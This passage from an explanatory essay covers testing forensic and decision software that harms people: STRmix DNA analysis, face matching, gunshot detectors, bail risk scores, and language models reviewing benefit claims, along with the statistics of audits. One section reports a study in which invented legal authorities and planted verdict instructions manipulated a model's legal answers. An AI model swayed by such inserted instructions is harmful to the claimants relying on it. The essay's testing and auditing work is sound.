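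A better test would compare three- and four-person mixtures of DNA from parents and children with the profiles of brothers and sisters whose DNA was absent. The comparison profile is part of the input, so a test that used strangers' profiles would miss the risk to relatives. Hausman and colleagues cite NIST guidance that relatives of true contributors can receive high ratios when the calculation assumes that unknown contributors are unrelated. The laboratory made that assumption and obtained ratios of at least a quintillion (a one followed by 18 zeros). It had asked for reference samples from the other children but never received them, and it had not validated STRmix's feature for handling relatives.

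Even this test might have been irrelevant to the trial. According to NACDL, the court found the DNA evidence unreliable and separately ruled it irrelevant under Rule 401, because nobody disputed that DNA from Johnston, Johnston's partner Monica and Doe was on their own comforter. The dispute was about how it got there. Prosecutors argued that the mixture of the child's DNA with Johnston's semen supported the accusation. Hausman and colleagues answered that Monica's DNA was apparently in all six mixtures too, and that the family's ordinary use of the bed could have left all of it. The prosecution's experts agreed that nobody could tell from the results how or when anyone's DNA had got there.

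STRmix does not address that question, so no choice of mixtures could test whether it answers it correctly. Swabs from unstained parts of the comforter would have been more useful, as the court noted, because they would have shown whose DNA was there anyway. The government appealed to the Second Circuit.

### Fixing the features in advance

The defence can limit disputes by writing down the features, their ranges and the number of test cases before anyone runs the program. Suppose a sound program has a 5% chance of failing on any one group through bad luck. The risk of a false alarm is 5% if the defence names one group beforehand, but 64% if it looks through the results for 20 independent groups and reports any failure.

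Advance commitment offers less protection when the data already exist. A lawyer who has read the published validation studies may know which groups produced errors before naming any. New mixtures solve this problem but cost more. The first results may also justify a second test. A court could allow one, provided the defence reported it as a follow-up and used fresh samples.

Abebe and colleagues suggest two resources that could make the choice of inputs depend less on individual lawyers. Scientists could sign general affidavits about a program's known weaknesses, which any defendant could file to justify their choice. They could also build testing tools that select suitable cases from a database once a lawyer has entered the features of the evidence. Because the scientists would do this work without a particular defendant in mind, prosecutors would find it harder to dismiss the choice as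 tailored to one case. General tools may still miss an unusual circumstance, such as a mother and daughter in the same car.

### Selection by both sides

Bellwether trials, which try a few sample cases in mass litigation such as the Vioxx lawsuits, offer some evidence about samples that parties choose. Their verdicts do not bind the other claimants but often influence settlements, so each side has a reason to put forward cases that favour it. Cohen and colleagues describe three main ways to select the cases: each side picks some, the court draws them at random, or the judge chooses, often after hearing the parties' recommendations.

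In the Vioxx litigation, only the plaintiffs' picks differed significantly from a random selection, but this does not show that plaintiffs are generally more selective than defendants. Cohen and colleagues also cite Villalón, who compared two other mass litigations and concluded that judges lean more towards random selection as the number of cases grows.

Bellwether trials are an imperfect analogy for software testing, because they are supposed to represent all the claims, whereas a defendant testing STRmix may deliberately choose hard samples. This is misleading when the defence presents the resulting error rate as the rate for the whole group.

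Letting each side remove test cases would cause the opposite problem. In jury selection, lawyers can remove some candidates without giving a reason. Cohen and colleagues cite research showing that prosecutors tend to remove younger people and defence lawyers older ones, which leaves fewer jurors at both ends of the age range. If developers could remove the hardest DNA mixtures and defendants the easiest, the remaining samples would be of middling difficulty, and the test might miss the failures that prompted it.

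Cohen and colleagues show that their procedure, in which one side divides the items into groups and the other picks from each, can be adapted to select any chosen points in the ranking, not just a middling sample. Suppose the court wants a test that leans towards the harder end of nine relevant mixtures. It could ask the defence to form one group of one and two groups of two. The defence would put the hardest mixture alone, pair the next two, then pair the two after those, leaving out the four easiest. The developer would then pick the easier mixture from each pair, so the test would use the fifth, seventh and ninth mixtures, counting from the easiest.

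### Approval by a judge

A judge can rule on the choice of inputs directly, with expert help if necessary. In Lewis, the magistrate judge appointed William Thompson, a specialist in forensic DNA evidence, as a special master to advise on scientific reliability. Thompson read the transcripts of two days of testimony, questioned witnesses on the third day and wrote a report, which the parties saw before making their final arguments. A special master could examine a proposed list of test inputs in the same way.

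Neutral experts may disagree too. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the trial court appointed two to assess STRmix. Both considered it reliable in general, but only one considered it reliable as applied to that case. The court excluded the evidence, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that disputes about the adequacy of testing generally provide "grist for adversarial examination, not grounds for exclusion". Bove took a similar view of TrueAllele in Anderson's case and left alleged flaws to cross-examination.

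If courts admit a program's output despite gaps in its validation, then to be consistent they should probably also admit a defendant's test despite reasonable objections to its inputs. The prosecution could then explain to the jury why the inputs were too hard or too unlike the evidence. Judges still need some control over the inputs, because a jury may struggle to judge such objections. Lowenstein's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, a law firm's account of a July 2026 ruling in a dispute over a painkiller, reports that the Second Circuit told trial judges to "strike a middle-ground" when they scrutinise experts. For test inputs, a judge might ask whether the defence had good reasons for its choice, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

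### Random draws within an agreed class

In the last method, the harmed party chooses a class of inputs but not the individual samples. The defence might specify six-person mixtures with 300 to 450 picograms of DNA, half of them including a parent and child. A computer would then draw the test cases at random from all the available mixtures of each kind. This would prevent the defendant from picking only mixtures that the system gets wrong.

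Suppose a class contains 200 mixtures and the program gets six of them wrong, an error rate of 3%. A random draw of 50 would include one or two of the six on average and give a fair estimate of the error rate for the class. But it would miss all six about 17% of the time, so the testers should run all 200 if they can.

Random draws help a defendant who has never used the program, because they don't require ranking the mixtures. But both sides must accept the class of mixtures to draw from, or the judge must impose one. If the two sides propose different classes, testing both may be easier than arguing about them. In Maryland v. Williams, the defence might have asked for 10:1:1 mixtures and the prosecution for all three-person mixtures with a contributor near 8%. Running both sets would have given the court two error rates, and if they had been similar, the argument about proportions would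 have mattered much less.

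## Testing face matching, risk scores and language models

Testers who prepare a 10:1:1 DNA mixture choose whose DNA goes into the tube, so they know the right answer before the program runs. They can also know it in advance with face matching and gunshot detection. With risk scores, they learn the right answer only for some people. With software that reviews benefit or insurance claims, officials may disagree about what the right answer is. A harmed party needs a different kind of test in each of these situations.

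### Face matching

*(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) describes how US police use face matching to identify strangers. An officer picks a probe photo, such as a still from a surveillance camera, and sometimes edits it. The software compares the probe photo with a gallery of photos of known people and lists the closest candidates. The officer then decides whether any of them is a possible match.

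The software gives each candidate a similarity score, and the operator can set a threshold to exclude candidates who score below it. Without a threshold, a search returns candidates even when the person in the probe photo is not in the gallery, and all of those candidates are innocent.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) lists nine wrongful arrests in which a face search led to a photo lineup and a witness picked the wrong person. In one case, a search using surveillance video returned an old booking photo of Porcha Woodruff, and the victim picked a different photo of her from a lineup. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy.

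To test the software for a case like Woodruff's, testers would recruit women of her age and ethnicity whose photos were not in the gallery. They would film the volunteers with the same model of camera, from the same distance and in similar light, and repeat any editing the police had done. They would then search the gallery the police used, or one of similar size and make-up, at the same threshold. Every candidate the software returned would be a false match. Finally, they would add the volunteers' photos to the gallery and search again to measure how often the software missed them.

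The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports part of such a test. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 police custody photos, using Cognitec, the facial recognition software in Britain's Police National Database. When the volunteer was in the gallery and no threshold was set, the right person came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the volunteer was not in the gallery, the false match rate depended on the threshold and on who was in the photo.

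| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches, everyone | False matches, white people | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was almost four times the overall rate. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so a combined rate for Black men and women would have hidden the problem, as the overall rate does. But only 60 Black women took part, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

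The operator decides which row of the table applies. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Test results at a strict threshold would be of little use to someone the police had found using a lenient one.

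The false-match rate also depends on the size of the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the rate grows in proportion to the gallery as long as the rate is small. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photos, about 100 times as many as the test gallery. By that rule, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 20%, although the rule is unreliable at rates that high. Argueta and colleagues add that the rate depends most on how many people in the gallery are from the same demographic group as the person in the probe photo. A Black woman challenging a match should therefore ask how many Black women the gallery contained.

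The volunteers' photos were also much better than most surveillance stills. All were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that a newer algorithm made no errors on the same photos within a range of thresholds. This is good evidence that the algorithm works on clear photos, but testers can't learn from such easy photos where it starts to fail.

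### Poor images and human reviewers

Blurred photos can produce fewer false matches than clear ones, contrary to what a defendant might expect. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated artificial faces, degraded them step by step, and searched for each one in a gallery of 167, which contained about half of the people they were looking for. Blur and low resolution made the software miss more people, but false matches were most common when images were close to their original quality. This is probably because blur lowers every similarity score, so fewer strangers pass a fixed threshold. Low contrast and excessive brightness, however, could produce many false matches. Error rates were generally higher for women and Black people.

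A defendant who insisted on blurred probe photos might therefore help the prosecution. But the protective effect of blur depends on the threshold. An officer who looks at the ten closest candidates without applying one will see strangers however low their scores. Cuellar and colleagues also used open-source software and changed one feature of the image at a time, whereas a real still may be dark, blurred and taken from an angle all at once.

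Testers should match those features directly rather than rely on the single quality score that some software gives an image. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports on tests by NIST and other bodies in which poor scores did not always predict matching failures.

The place and time of day may matter as well. In the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of Corsight, volunteers on a watchlist walked past live police cameras in London and Cardiff. At one threshold, the software recognised them 84% of the time on one day in Oxford Street and 93% of the time on a day at Piccadilly Circus. All five days of filming were bright and sunny, so a person the software had matched at night would need a new test. Testers would also need many volunteers, rather than many walks by a few. At a lower threshold, with the volunteers left off the watchlist, ten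 people triggered 21 false alerts.

People can add their own errors after the software has finished. In Robert Williams's case, another of the nine wrongful arrests, the software returned 243 candidates and an examiner chose the ninth. Argueta and colleagues cite research in which longer lists led examiners to make more mistakes. They also cite research suggesting that better software can make the examiner's job harder, because the strangers it finds look more like the person in the probe photo.

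In their own experiment, participants acting as witnesses studied photos of a man and then tried to pick him out of a lineup of six. Some lineups replaced him with the closest lookalike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photos. Larger galleries made participants more likely to choose the lookalike, and more confident when they did. The experiment used only eight men as targets, all African-American, and real galleries can hold tens of millions of photos. Still, it suggests that a case-matched test should continue through the officer's review and the lineup, since a false match that every officer would reject does much less harm than one that convinces a witness.

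A defendant with several photos in the gallery could also ask for a check on the original search. If the probe photo shows the defendant, the defendant's other photos should also rank near the top, but they may rank much lower if the defendant merely looks like the culprit in one photo. Bhatta and Dhakal (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, trained a classifier to predict from these ranks whether the person in the probe photo was in the gallery. They found the approach viable even with blur, low resolution and sunglasses, and about equally accurate across demographic groups. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) describes a related method that was more accurate than a score threshold in tests that varied the number of people in the gallery and the number of photos of each person. The check uses the actual probe photo and gallery, so the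 two sides don't need to agree on test images.

### Gunshot detection

Testers of a gunshot detector can make the sounds themselves. Suppose an alert came from a street beside a building site on a night when people were letting off fireworks. Testers could set off fireworks and run construction machinery on the same street at known times and places, and count how often the detector reported gunfire. They could also fire blanks to find out how often it missed gunshots. If live tests were impractical, they could mix recorded shots and fireworks with recordings of the street and run the software on the result, though this would not test where the microphones were placed.

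The choice of sounds matters because software can mistake some of them for gunfire. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a set of gunshot recordings, lists fireworks, construction work and backfiring cars as examples, and calls reliable classification an open problem. According to *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification* (2026), critics have accused ShotSpotter, a system that US police have used for nearly 30 years, of confusing the same sounds with gunfire. These statements aren't measured error rates, so a defendant could use them to justify testing ShotSpotter with fireworks, but not to estimate how often it mistakes fireworks for gunfire.

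Echoes cause a different error, false alarms, though detectors on the same street can differ in how many they produce. In a field test described in *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (2026), heavy reverberation led an existing detection method to produce up to three false alarms for each sound. A new method produced only one in the whole test and was about 97% accurate.

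Testers should choose what to measure based on how prosecutors use the alert. If prosecutors use it to prove that someone fired a gun, false alarms from fireworks matter most. If they use it to prove that there were four shots rather than two, testers should measure how often the system counts echoes as shots. If they use it to place the defendant at a particular corner, the error in location matters. *Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (2025), which concerns military detectors mounted on vehicles, notes that engine noise often reduces detection and causes more errors in locating the shooter. Traffic noise may cause similar problems for a detector beside a busy road, but testers would need to test it there to learn how much.

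### Risk scores and missing outcomes

A judge at a bail hearing may consult a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have turned up. This is called the selective-labels problem, because the outcome, or label, is available only for people whom judges released. Testers cannot solve it by inventing defendants, because nobody knows what an invented person would do.

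Suppose a score gives each of 100 people a 40% risk of missing court. Judges release 40 of them, ten of whom miss court, and detain the other 60. The rate among those released is 25%, which makes the score look too pessimistic. But the judges may have detained the people most likely to disappear. If none of the 60 would have missed court, the true rate for all 100 is 10%. If all of them would have, it is 70%. The predicted 40% is well within that range, so a defendant cannot use these figures to show that the score is wrong, and the developer cannot use them to show that it is right.

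Testers can narrow the range by looking at people whom judges nearly always release. Courts that assign cases to judges at random offer one way to do this. Suppose a lenient judge in the same court releases 90 out of 100 people with the same score, and 27 of those 90 miss court. Even if all ten detained people would have missed court, the rate would be 37%, below the predicted 40%. Chance could easily explain a gap of three percentage points among 100 people, but it would be unlikely to explain the same gap among 2,000.

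The harmed party can choose groups with this in mind. A young first-time defendant might ask how accurate the score is for other young first-time defendants, because judges may have released most of them. A defendant with a long record has a harder task, because judges may have detained nearly all similar defendants.

If testers treated missing outcomes the way Abebe and colleagues treat groups that are too small, a score would fail for any group in which judges detained most people. A developer could fairly object that nothing they did would make the score pass. Alternatively, testers could fail a score only if its prediction fell outside the whole possible range. Scores would then pass most easily where judges released the fewest people, so the missing data would put defendants at a disadvantage.

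Abebe and colleagues disagree with legal scholars who treat a risk score as enough to establish the error rate for an individual, because the score's validity is itself in question.

Someone whom software has flagged for benefit fraud is in a better position, because the agency can learn how many flags were wrong if investigators check every flagged claim. If 150 of 200 flagged claimants turn out to be entitled to their money, 75% of the flags were false. The agency cannot tell how much fraud it misses, because it has no outcomes for claimants the software did not flag. The figure for false flags is reliable only if investigators judge each claim on its merits rather than assuming the software was right.

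Some tests do not need outcome data. A defendant can correct a mistaken entry, such as someone else's conviction, and see how much the score changes. Two staff members can fill in the same questionnaire separately to see whether they get the same score. These tests can expose a mistake in one person's score, but they cannot show whether people with that score really miss court 40% of the time.

### Language models and disputed answers

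An agency or insurer might use a language model to summarise a claim, grade the evidence or recommend a decision. Testers may have no agreed answer to compare the output with, because two experienced caseworkers might disagree about the same file and both have good reasons. Testers can still check whether the output depends on details that should make no difference.

In a paired test, the claimant's representative makes a copy of the claimant's own file, changes one fact that is legally irrelevant, and runs both versions. If x is the original file, τ is the change and f is the model, then the model should satisfy

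f(x) = f(τ(x))

This notation comes from *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which also tests changes that should alter the result. For instance, if someone took property by deceiving its owner rather than by stealth, the offence might change from theft to fraud, and the model's answer should change with it.

Paired tests avoid most of the arguments about relevance that arose in Ortiz's case, because the test input is the claimant's own file with one change. The parties may still disagree about whether the changed fact is irrelevant. An address should not affect whether someone is disabled, for example, but it may decide whether they live in the right district to claim. A paired test can also understate a bias, because a model may still infer ethnicity from a school or a language in the file after testers change the name.

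Chen and colleagues built 8,000 test cases from Chinese criminal law and asked models which statutes applied. When they added misleading material that should have made no difference, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded by newer versions, gave the same answer only about 6% of the time. The additions were deliberately hostile, and the team's framework of attacks includes invented legal authorities and instructions to reach a particular verdict. The result therefore shows how easily someone could manipulate the model, but not how often a claimant's ethnicity or address would change an outcome. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model changes its answer when given the same file twice.

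When a change in the facts should have changed the answer, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer and 0.69 for naming the correct statutes. The second score is more informative because a model that answered at random would also change its answer often.

The team's own system, LexGuard, compares the case with the written rule. Language models extract the facts while arguing for the prosecution and the defence, and a logic program then checks whether those facts meet each condition in the statute. In cases involving easily confused offences, LexGuard identified exactly the right ones 89% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 alone. But it still gave a consistent answer only 26% of the time with the misleading additions.

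Testers can check an output against the written rule without special software by agreeing on the facts and applying the rule by hand. This works well for a condition such as an income limit, but badly for one such as "reasonable" care. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard cannot fully capture rules that are deliberately vague.

Testers can check a summary in a similar way by adding a known fact to the file. If the rule requires medical evidence, they can add a doctor's letter and see whether the summary mentions it, without having to agree on what a perfect summary would contain.

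### A benefits claim, run 200 times

In this invented example, an agency makes hardship payments to people who earn less than $1,500 a month, have less than $2,000 in savings and face an unavoidable expense. A language model reads each file and recommends paying or refusing. It recommends refusing a claimant whose file mentions a ten-year-old conviction for shoplifting, which is irrelevant under the rule. The claimant's adviser makes a copy of the file that omits the conviction. Testers run the model 100 times on each version and pair the runs in order, first with first and second with second.

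| | Copy: refuse | Copy: pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: refuse | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Original: pay | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two versions gave different results in 44 of the 100 pairs, a flip rate of 44%. But the model's results also vary between runs of the same file. It refuses the original file 80% of the time, so two runs of that file would differ about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The model would therefore fail a flip-rate limit of, say, 5% whether or not the conviction affected its results.

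The direction of the flips is a better guide. Removing the conviction turned a refusal into a payment 32 times and a payment into a refusal only 12 times. If the conviction had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. To check that deleting any sentence wouldn't have the same effect, testers should also remove an irrelevant one of similar length, such as a sentence giving the claimant's preferred time for phone calls.

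They should also make a change that ought to matter, such as raising the claimant's income to $3,000 a month, and check that the model then refuses the claim every time. Without this check, a model that approved every claim would get a perfect flip rate of zero.

Suppose both sides agree that the claimant earns $1,200 a month, has $300 in savings and needs to replace a broken boiler, which counts as an unavoidable expense. The rule then requires payment, so all 80 refusals of the original file and all 60 refusals of the copy were wrong. The conviction therefore accounts for only a quarter of the errors on the original file. If the agency disputed whether the boiler was an unavoidable expense, comparing the decisions with the rule would no longer establish whether the refusals were wrong, but the paired test would still show that the conviction had affected the outcome.

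The model's output varied across repeated runs, and an agency would probably run it only once, so this claimant's result would depend partly on luck. The operator can often change a setting to make the model give the same output almost every time, but that would hide the inconsistency without making the output correct. Testers could still look for inconsistency by rewriting the file in several equivalent ways and checking whether the recommendation changed.

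### New versions and special treatment

By the time a harmed party arranges a test, the operator may have changed the system. Testing the new version, whether it is better or worse, may reveal little about the earlier decision. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the Police National Database used version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9. A Cognitec manager told the outlet that upgrades since version 5.5 had made matching more accurate and significantly reduced bias. Even if they did, they do not help someone whom police matched with version 5.5, so the laboratory was right to test that version.

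Operators can reduce the problem by keeping old versions available and recording the version, settings and exact input for each decision. They also need to record what was in the gallery at the time of a face search, and the instructions that accompanied the file given to a language model. A language model an agency uses through another company's service may be harder to preserve, because that company decides when to replace it.

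Testers should begin by rerunning the original input. If a face search returns different candidates, something has changed and the testers need to find out what. If a language model's answers vary from run to run, testers need to rerun the input several times, because a single different answer proves little. If the old version of the system no longer exists, testing the new one is still useful when the two are similar, but someone has to show that they are. The operator can usually do that more easily than the claimant.

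An operator may also handle test cases more carefully than ordinary ones, intentionally or not. Staff who know that a result will go to court may double-check an input or pass it to a more experienced colleague. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec included an ordinary form of such help. Researchers used a software feature to mark the position of the eyes by hand in 28 probe photos whose first results looked odd. The report openly describes this step, and police can use it too. But if the officers in a particular case did not, a test that included it might make the software look more accurate than it was for that defendant.

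The best way to keep staff from treating test cases differently is to mix them with ordinary work, so that staff cannot tell which is which. Someone outside the operator's staff would hold the list of test cases and the right answers. When this is impossible, testers can compare the records of how staff handled test cases and ordinary cases, including the time taken and any corrections.

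## What a failure or a pass proves

People may use a test result to support three different claims about a system, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | One confirmed failure, however the tester found it |
| The system fails this often on cases like this one | A sample of similar cases, chosen without regard to whether the system fails on them |
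| The system failed in this case | The right answer for this case, or strong evidence of it |

Suppose Ortiz's lawyers had searched until they found a six-person mixture for which STRmix, with five contributors entered, gave a non-contributor a likelihood ratio of a million. The failure would be real even though they had gone looking for it, and it would weaken the prosecution's argument that miscounting the contributors produces only low false ratios, none above 539 in the laboratory's own study. But it would not show how often such errors occur, since the lawyers might have tried ten mixtures or 10,000.

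People who test AI systems draw the same distinction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" because it turns up examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common they are. Three Microsoft researchers, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), write in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that "discovery is not prevalence". To estimate how common a failure is, a tester needs a defined population of cases, a way of sampling from it, and a count of all the cases tested, including those the system handled correctly.

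Sometimes it is enough to know that a failure is possible. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon even once, which may justify restricting access whatever the failure rate. A juror usually needs the rate, because almost any forensic method can fail and the juror has to decide how much weight to give the one used in the case.

Statistical validation supports claims about distributions of cases, not single ones, as Abebe and colleagues point out, so even a well-measured error rate does not establish what happened in a particular case. If STRmix falsely included 6% of non-contributors on mixtures like the one from Ortiz's gun, it would be a version of the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude that there was a 6% chance that Ortiz never touched the gun.

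The harmed party needs to know the right answer to show that an output was wrong. The benefits claimant in the earlier example knew it, because both sides agreed on facts that required the agency to pay. Ortiz's lawyers didn't, but they could have asked for a rerun of the original data with six contributors entered, if the program could do it. A much lower ratio would have shown that the result depended on the disputed count, but not which count was right.

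### The worst of 20 groups

A defendant who tests many kinds of input will probably find one with a high error rate, even if the program is equally good at all of them. Suppose a program's true rate of false inclusions is 2% for every kind of mixture, and the defence tests 20 separate groups of 50 cases. The average group will have one error. The chance that a particular group has three or more, an observed rate of at least 6%, is

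1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> − 50(0.02)(0.98<sup>49</sup>) − 1,225(0.02<sup>2</sup>)(0.98<sup>48</sup>) ≈ 0.078

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no errors, one error and two errors. The chance that at least one of the 20 groups has three or more errors is then

1 − (1 − 0.078)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.80

So about 80% of the time, the defence could truthfully report a group with an error rate at least three times the real one. The lawyers wouldn't have to be dishonest, because if the worst group happened to be degraded mixtures, they could easily think of a reason why the program struggles with degraded DNA.

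A stricter test reduces these false alarms but misses more real weaknesses. The table gives the chance of various results in one group of 50 cases.

| True error rate in the group | No errors | Three or more errors | Six or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 6% | 5% | 58% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 89% | 38% |

One remedy is to test the worst group again on fresh cases. If the program fails only when the group has three or more errors both times, the risk of a false alarm drops from 80% to about 6%. But a group with a true error rate of 6% would fail both rounds only about 34% of the time. If the second round used 200 fresh cases and counted eight or more errors as a failure, the risk of a false alarm would be about 4%, and the test would catch the 6% group about 54% of the time. For DNA, 200 more test cases may mean months of laboratory work.

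When fresh cases are unavailable, testers can raise the threshold instead. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 20 groups and an overall risk of 5%, each group is allowed a risk of 0.25%, so a group of 50 cases would need six errors to fail. False alarms become very rare, but the test would catch a group with a true error rate of 6% only 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% only 38% of the time. A defendant with a small budget would usually do better to use it on fresh cases for one suspicious group.

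### Auditing many overlapping groups

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be when groups overlap. A degraded four-person mixture belongs to the degraded group, the four-person group and the group that combines them, so one error counts in all three. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, estimate the effect of this overlap from the test results themselves, using a technique called the bootstrap:

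1. Draw cases at random from the test results, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Calculate how far each group's error rate in the new set is from its rate in the original, adjust for the size of the group, and record the largest difference.
3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Find the value that the largest difference exceeds only 5% of the time, and use it to set the margin of error for every group.

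In large samples, there is a 95% chance that the resulting bounds are correct for all the groups at once. A lawyer can therefore pick the worst group from the results and quote its bound without exaggerating, provided the group was in the collection from the start.

A second version of the method flags groups that seem to do badly. It offers a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than a chosen share of the flags, such as 10%, are false. Cherian and Candès applied it to COMPAS, a risk score that predicts reoffending, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were at least five percentage points more likely than average to get a high-risk score. Earlier work had found such a gap for African-American defendants. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25, and among African-American defendants it found the problem mainly among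 the younger ones.

They accept the weaker guarantee because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate of good performance. That makes sense before a system is in use, when a flag leads to further investigation. At a trial there may be no further investigation, and a false flag could discredit sound evidence against a guilty person. The guarantee also holds on average across flags, but a defendant typically relies on a single flag. A court should therefore prefer the simultaneous bounds, or treat a flag as a reason to run a fresh test.

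The bounds and certificates require a lot of data. In one simulation, the method certified 27% of the groups that should have been certified when there were 200 cases in total, 56% with 800 and 71% with 1,600. In another, where many groups were probably close to the limit, it certified only 6% even with 1,600 cases. The guarantee is also less dependable in small samples. In one simulation with 200 cases, the bounds were all correct only 81% of the time, when they should have been 90% of the time.

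Some newer methods are designed to get more out of scarce data. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes one by Gao and Gronsbell that adds cases without known answers and estimates the missing answers. An agency with thousands of unchecked claims and a few hundred checked ones might benefit if the estimates are good.

### The same arithmetic for the prosecution

Prosecutors' evidence can also depend on many comparisons that nobody mentions in court. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) examines how experts match a cut wire to the tool that cut it. The expert slides the wire along a test cut made with the tool to find where the scratches line up best. For a 2 mm wire and a two-sided blade 15 mm long, this involves at least 15 separate comparisons.

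Studies of similar marks, mostly on bullets, suggest a false-match rate of about 2% for one comparison. At that rate, 15 independent comparisons would produce at least one false match about 26% of the time. The figure is rough, because Vanderplas and colleagues found no studies that measured error rates for wires.

They recommend that experts who search a database report how many entries they searched, how many results the search returned and how many they examined by hand. It would be hard to justify asking this of only one side, whether prosecutors or defendants who search for a program's failures.

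### No errors in 50 cases

Small samples can also make a program look better than it is. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets 50 independent cases right is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so a program that gets all 50 cases right could plausibly still be wrong about one time in 17.

Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. If none of n patients has a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 patients. The earlier worked example used a two-sided interval, which is more cautious and would give 7.1%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. So 1,000 clean results offer little reassurance about six-person mixtures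 if only 50 of them involved such mixtures.

The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. A program with no errors in 50 cases may well have a true error rate of 0.1%, so a lawyer who told the jury that it errs 6% of the time would be misusing the rule. Testers would need about 3,000 cases without an error to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a study reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how many patients they studied. The rule of three accounts only for sample size. If testers count only likelihood ratios above 1,000 as false inclusions, finding none does not rule out a false ratio of 587.

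### Who should bear the uncertainty

When there are too few cases to settle whether a program is good enough, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to assign it. An "optimist" assumes that a model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" assumes that it does not until there is proof that it does.

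With a small sample, the verdict can depend more on who has the burden of proof than on the test results. Suppose the limit is a 2% error rate, there are 50 cases, and whoever has the burden must prove their claim with 95% confidence. If critics must prove that the program exceeds the limit, it passes even with three errors, because a program with a true error rate of 2% would make at least that many about 8% of the time. If defenders must prove that it meets the limit, it fails even with no errors, because its true rate could still be 5.8%. The burden of proof therefore decides the verdict for any result from zero to three errors.

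Abebe and colleagues propose a pessimist's rule, under which the check fails if a group is too small. One argument for it is that, under the optimist's rule, a developer whose program has a weakness is better off not collecting the data that would reveal it. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on growing shares of standard datasets, and found that even the optimist's measure generally improved with more data. But they also used the extra data for training, which tends to improve a model. Extra test mixtures do not improve a finished DNA program, so its developer would have less reason to collect them.

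A looser standard for small groups can leave their members with no protection. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a definition of fairness by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies the gap in performance by the group's share of the population. If the limit on this product is 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still count as fair. A defendant with an unusual DNA sample would be similarly unprotected if courts overlooked poor performance on rare mixtures.

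The pessimist's rule can exclude good evidence. Some combinations of features are so rare that no laboratory will ever have enough examples, yet a program may handle them well. The rule is easier to defend when the operator could easily produce the missing data.

The burden of proof should also depend on what each side claims. A prosecutor who tells a jury that a ratio of 542 million is reliable should have to show that the program works on samples of that kind. A defence lawyer who tells the jury that the program is wrong 6% of the time should have to prove that figure. If there are too few cases to support either statement, the conclusion should be that nobody knows. Palia and colleagues argue that evaluators should be able to record "insufficient evidence" as a result, and that they should name the person who decides to accept the remaining uncertainty.

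### An objection from AI benchmarks

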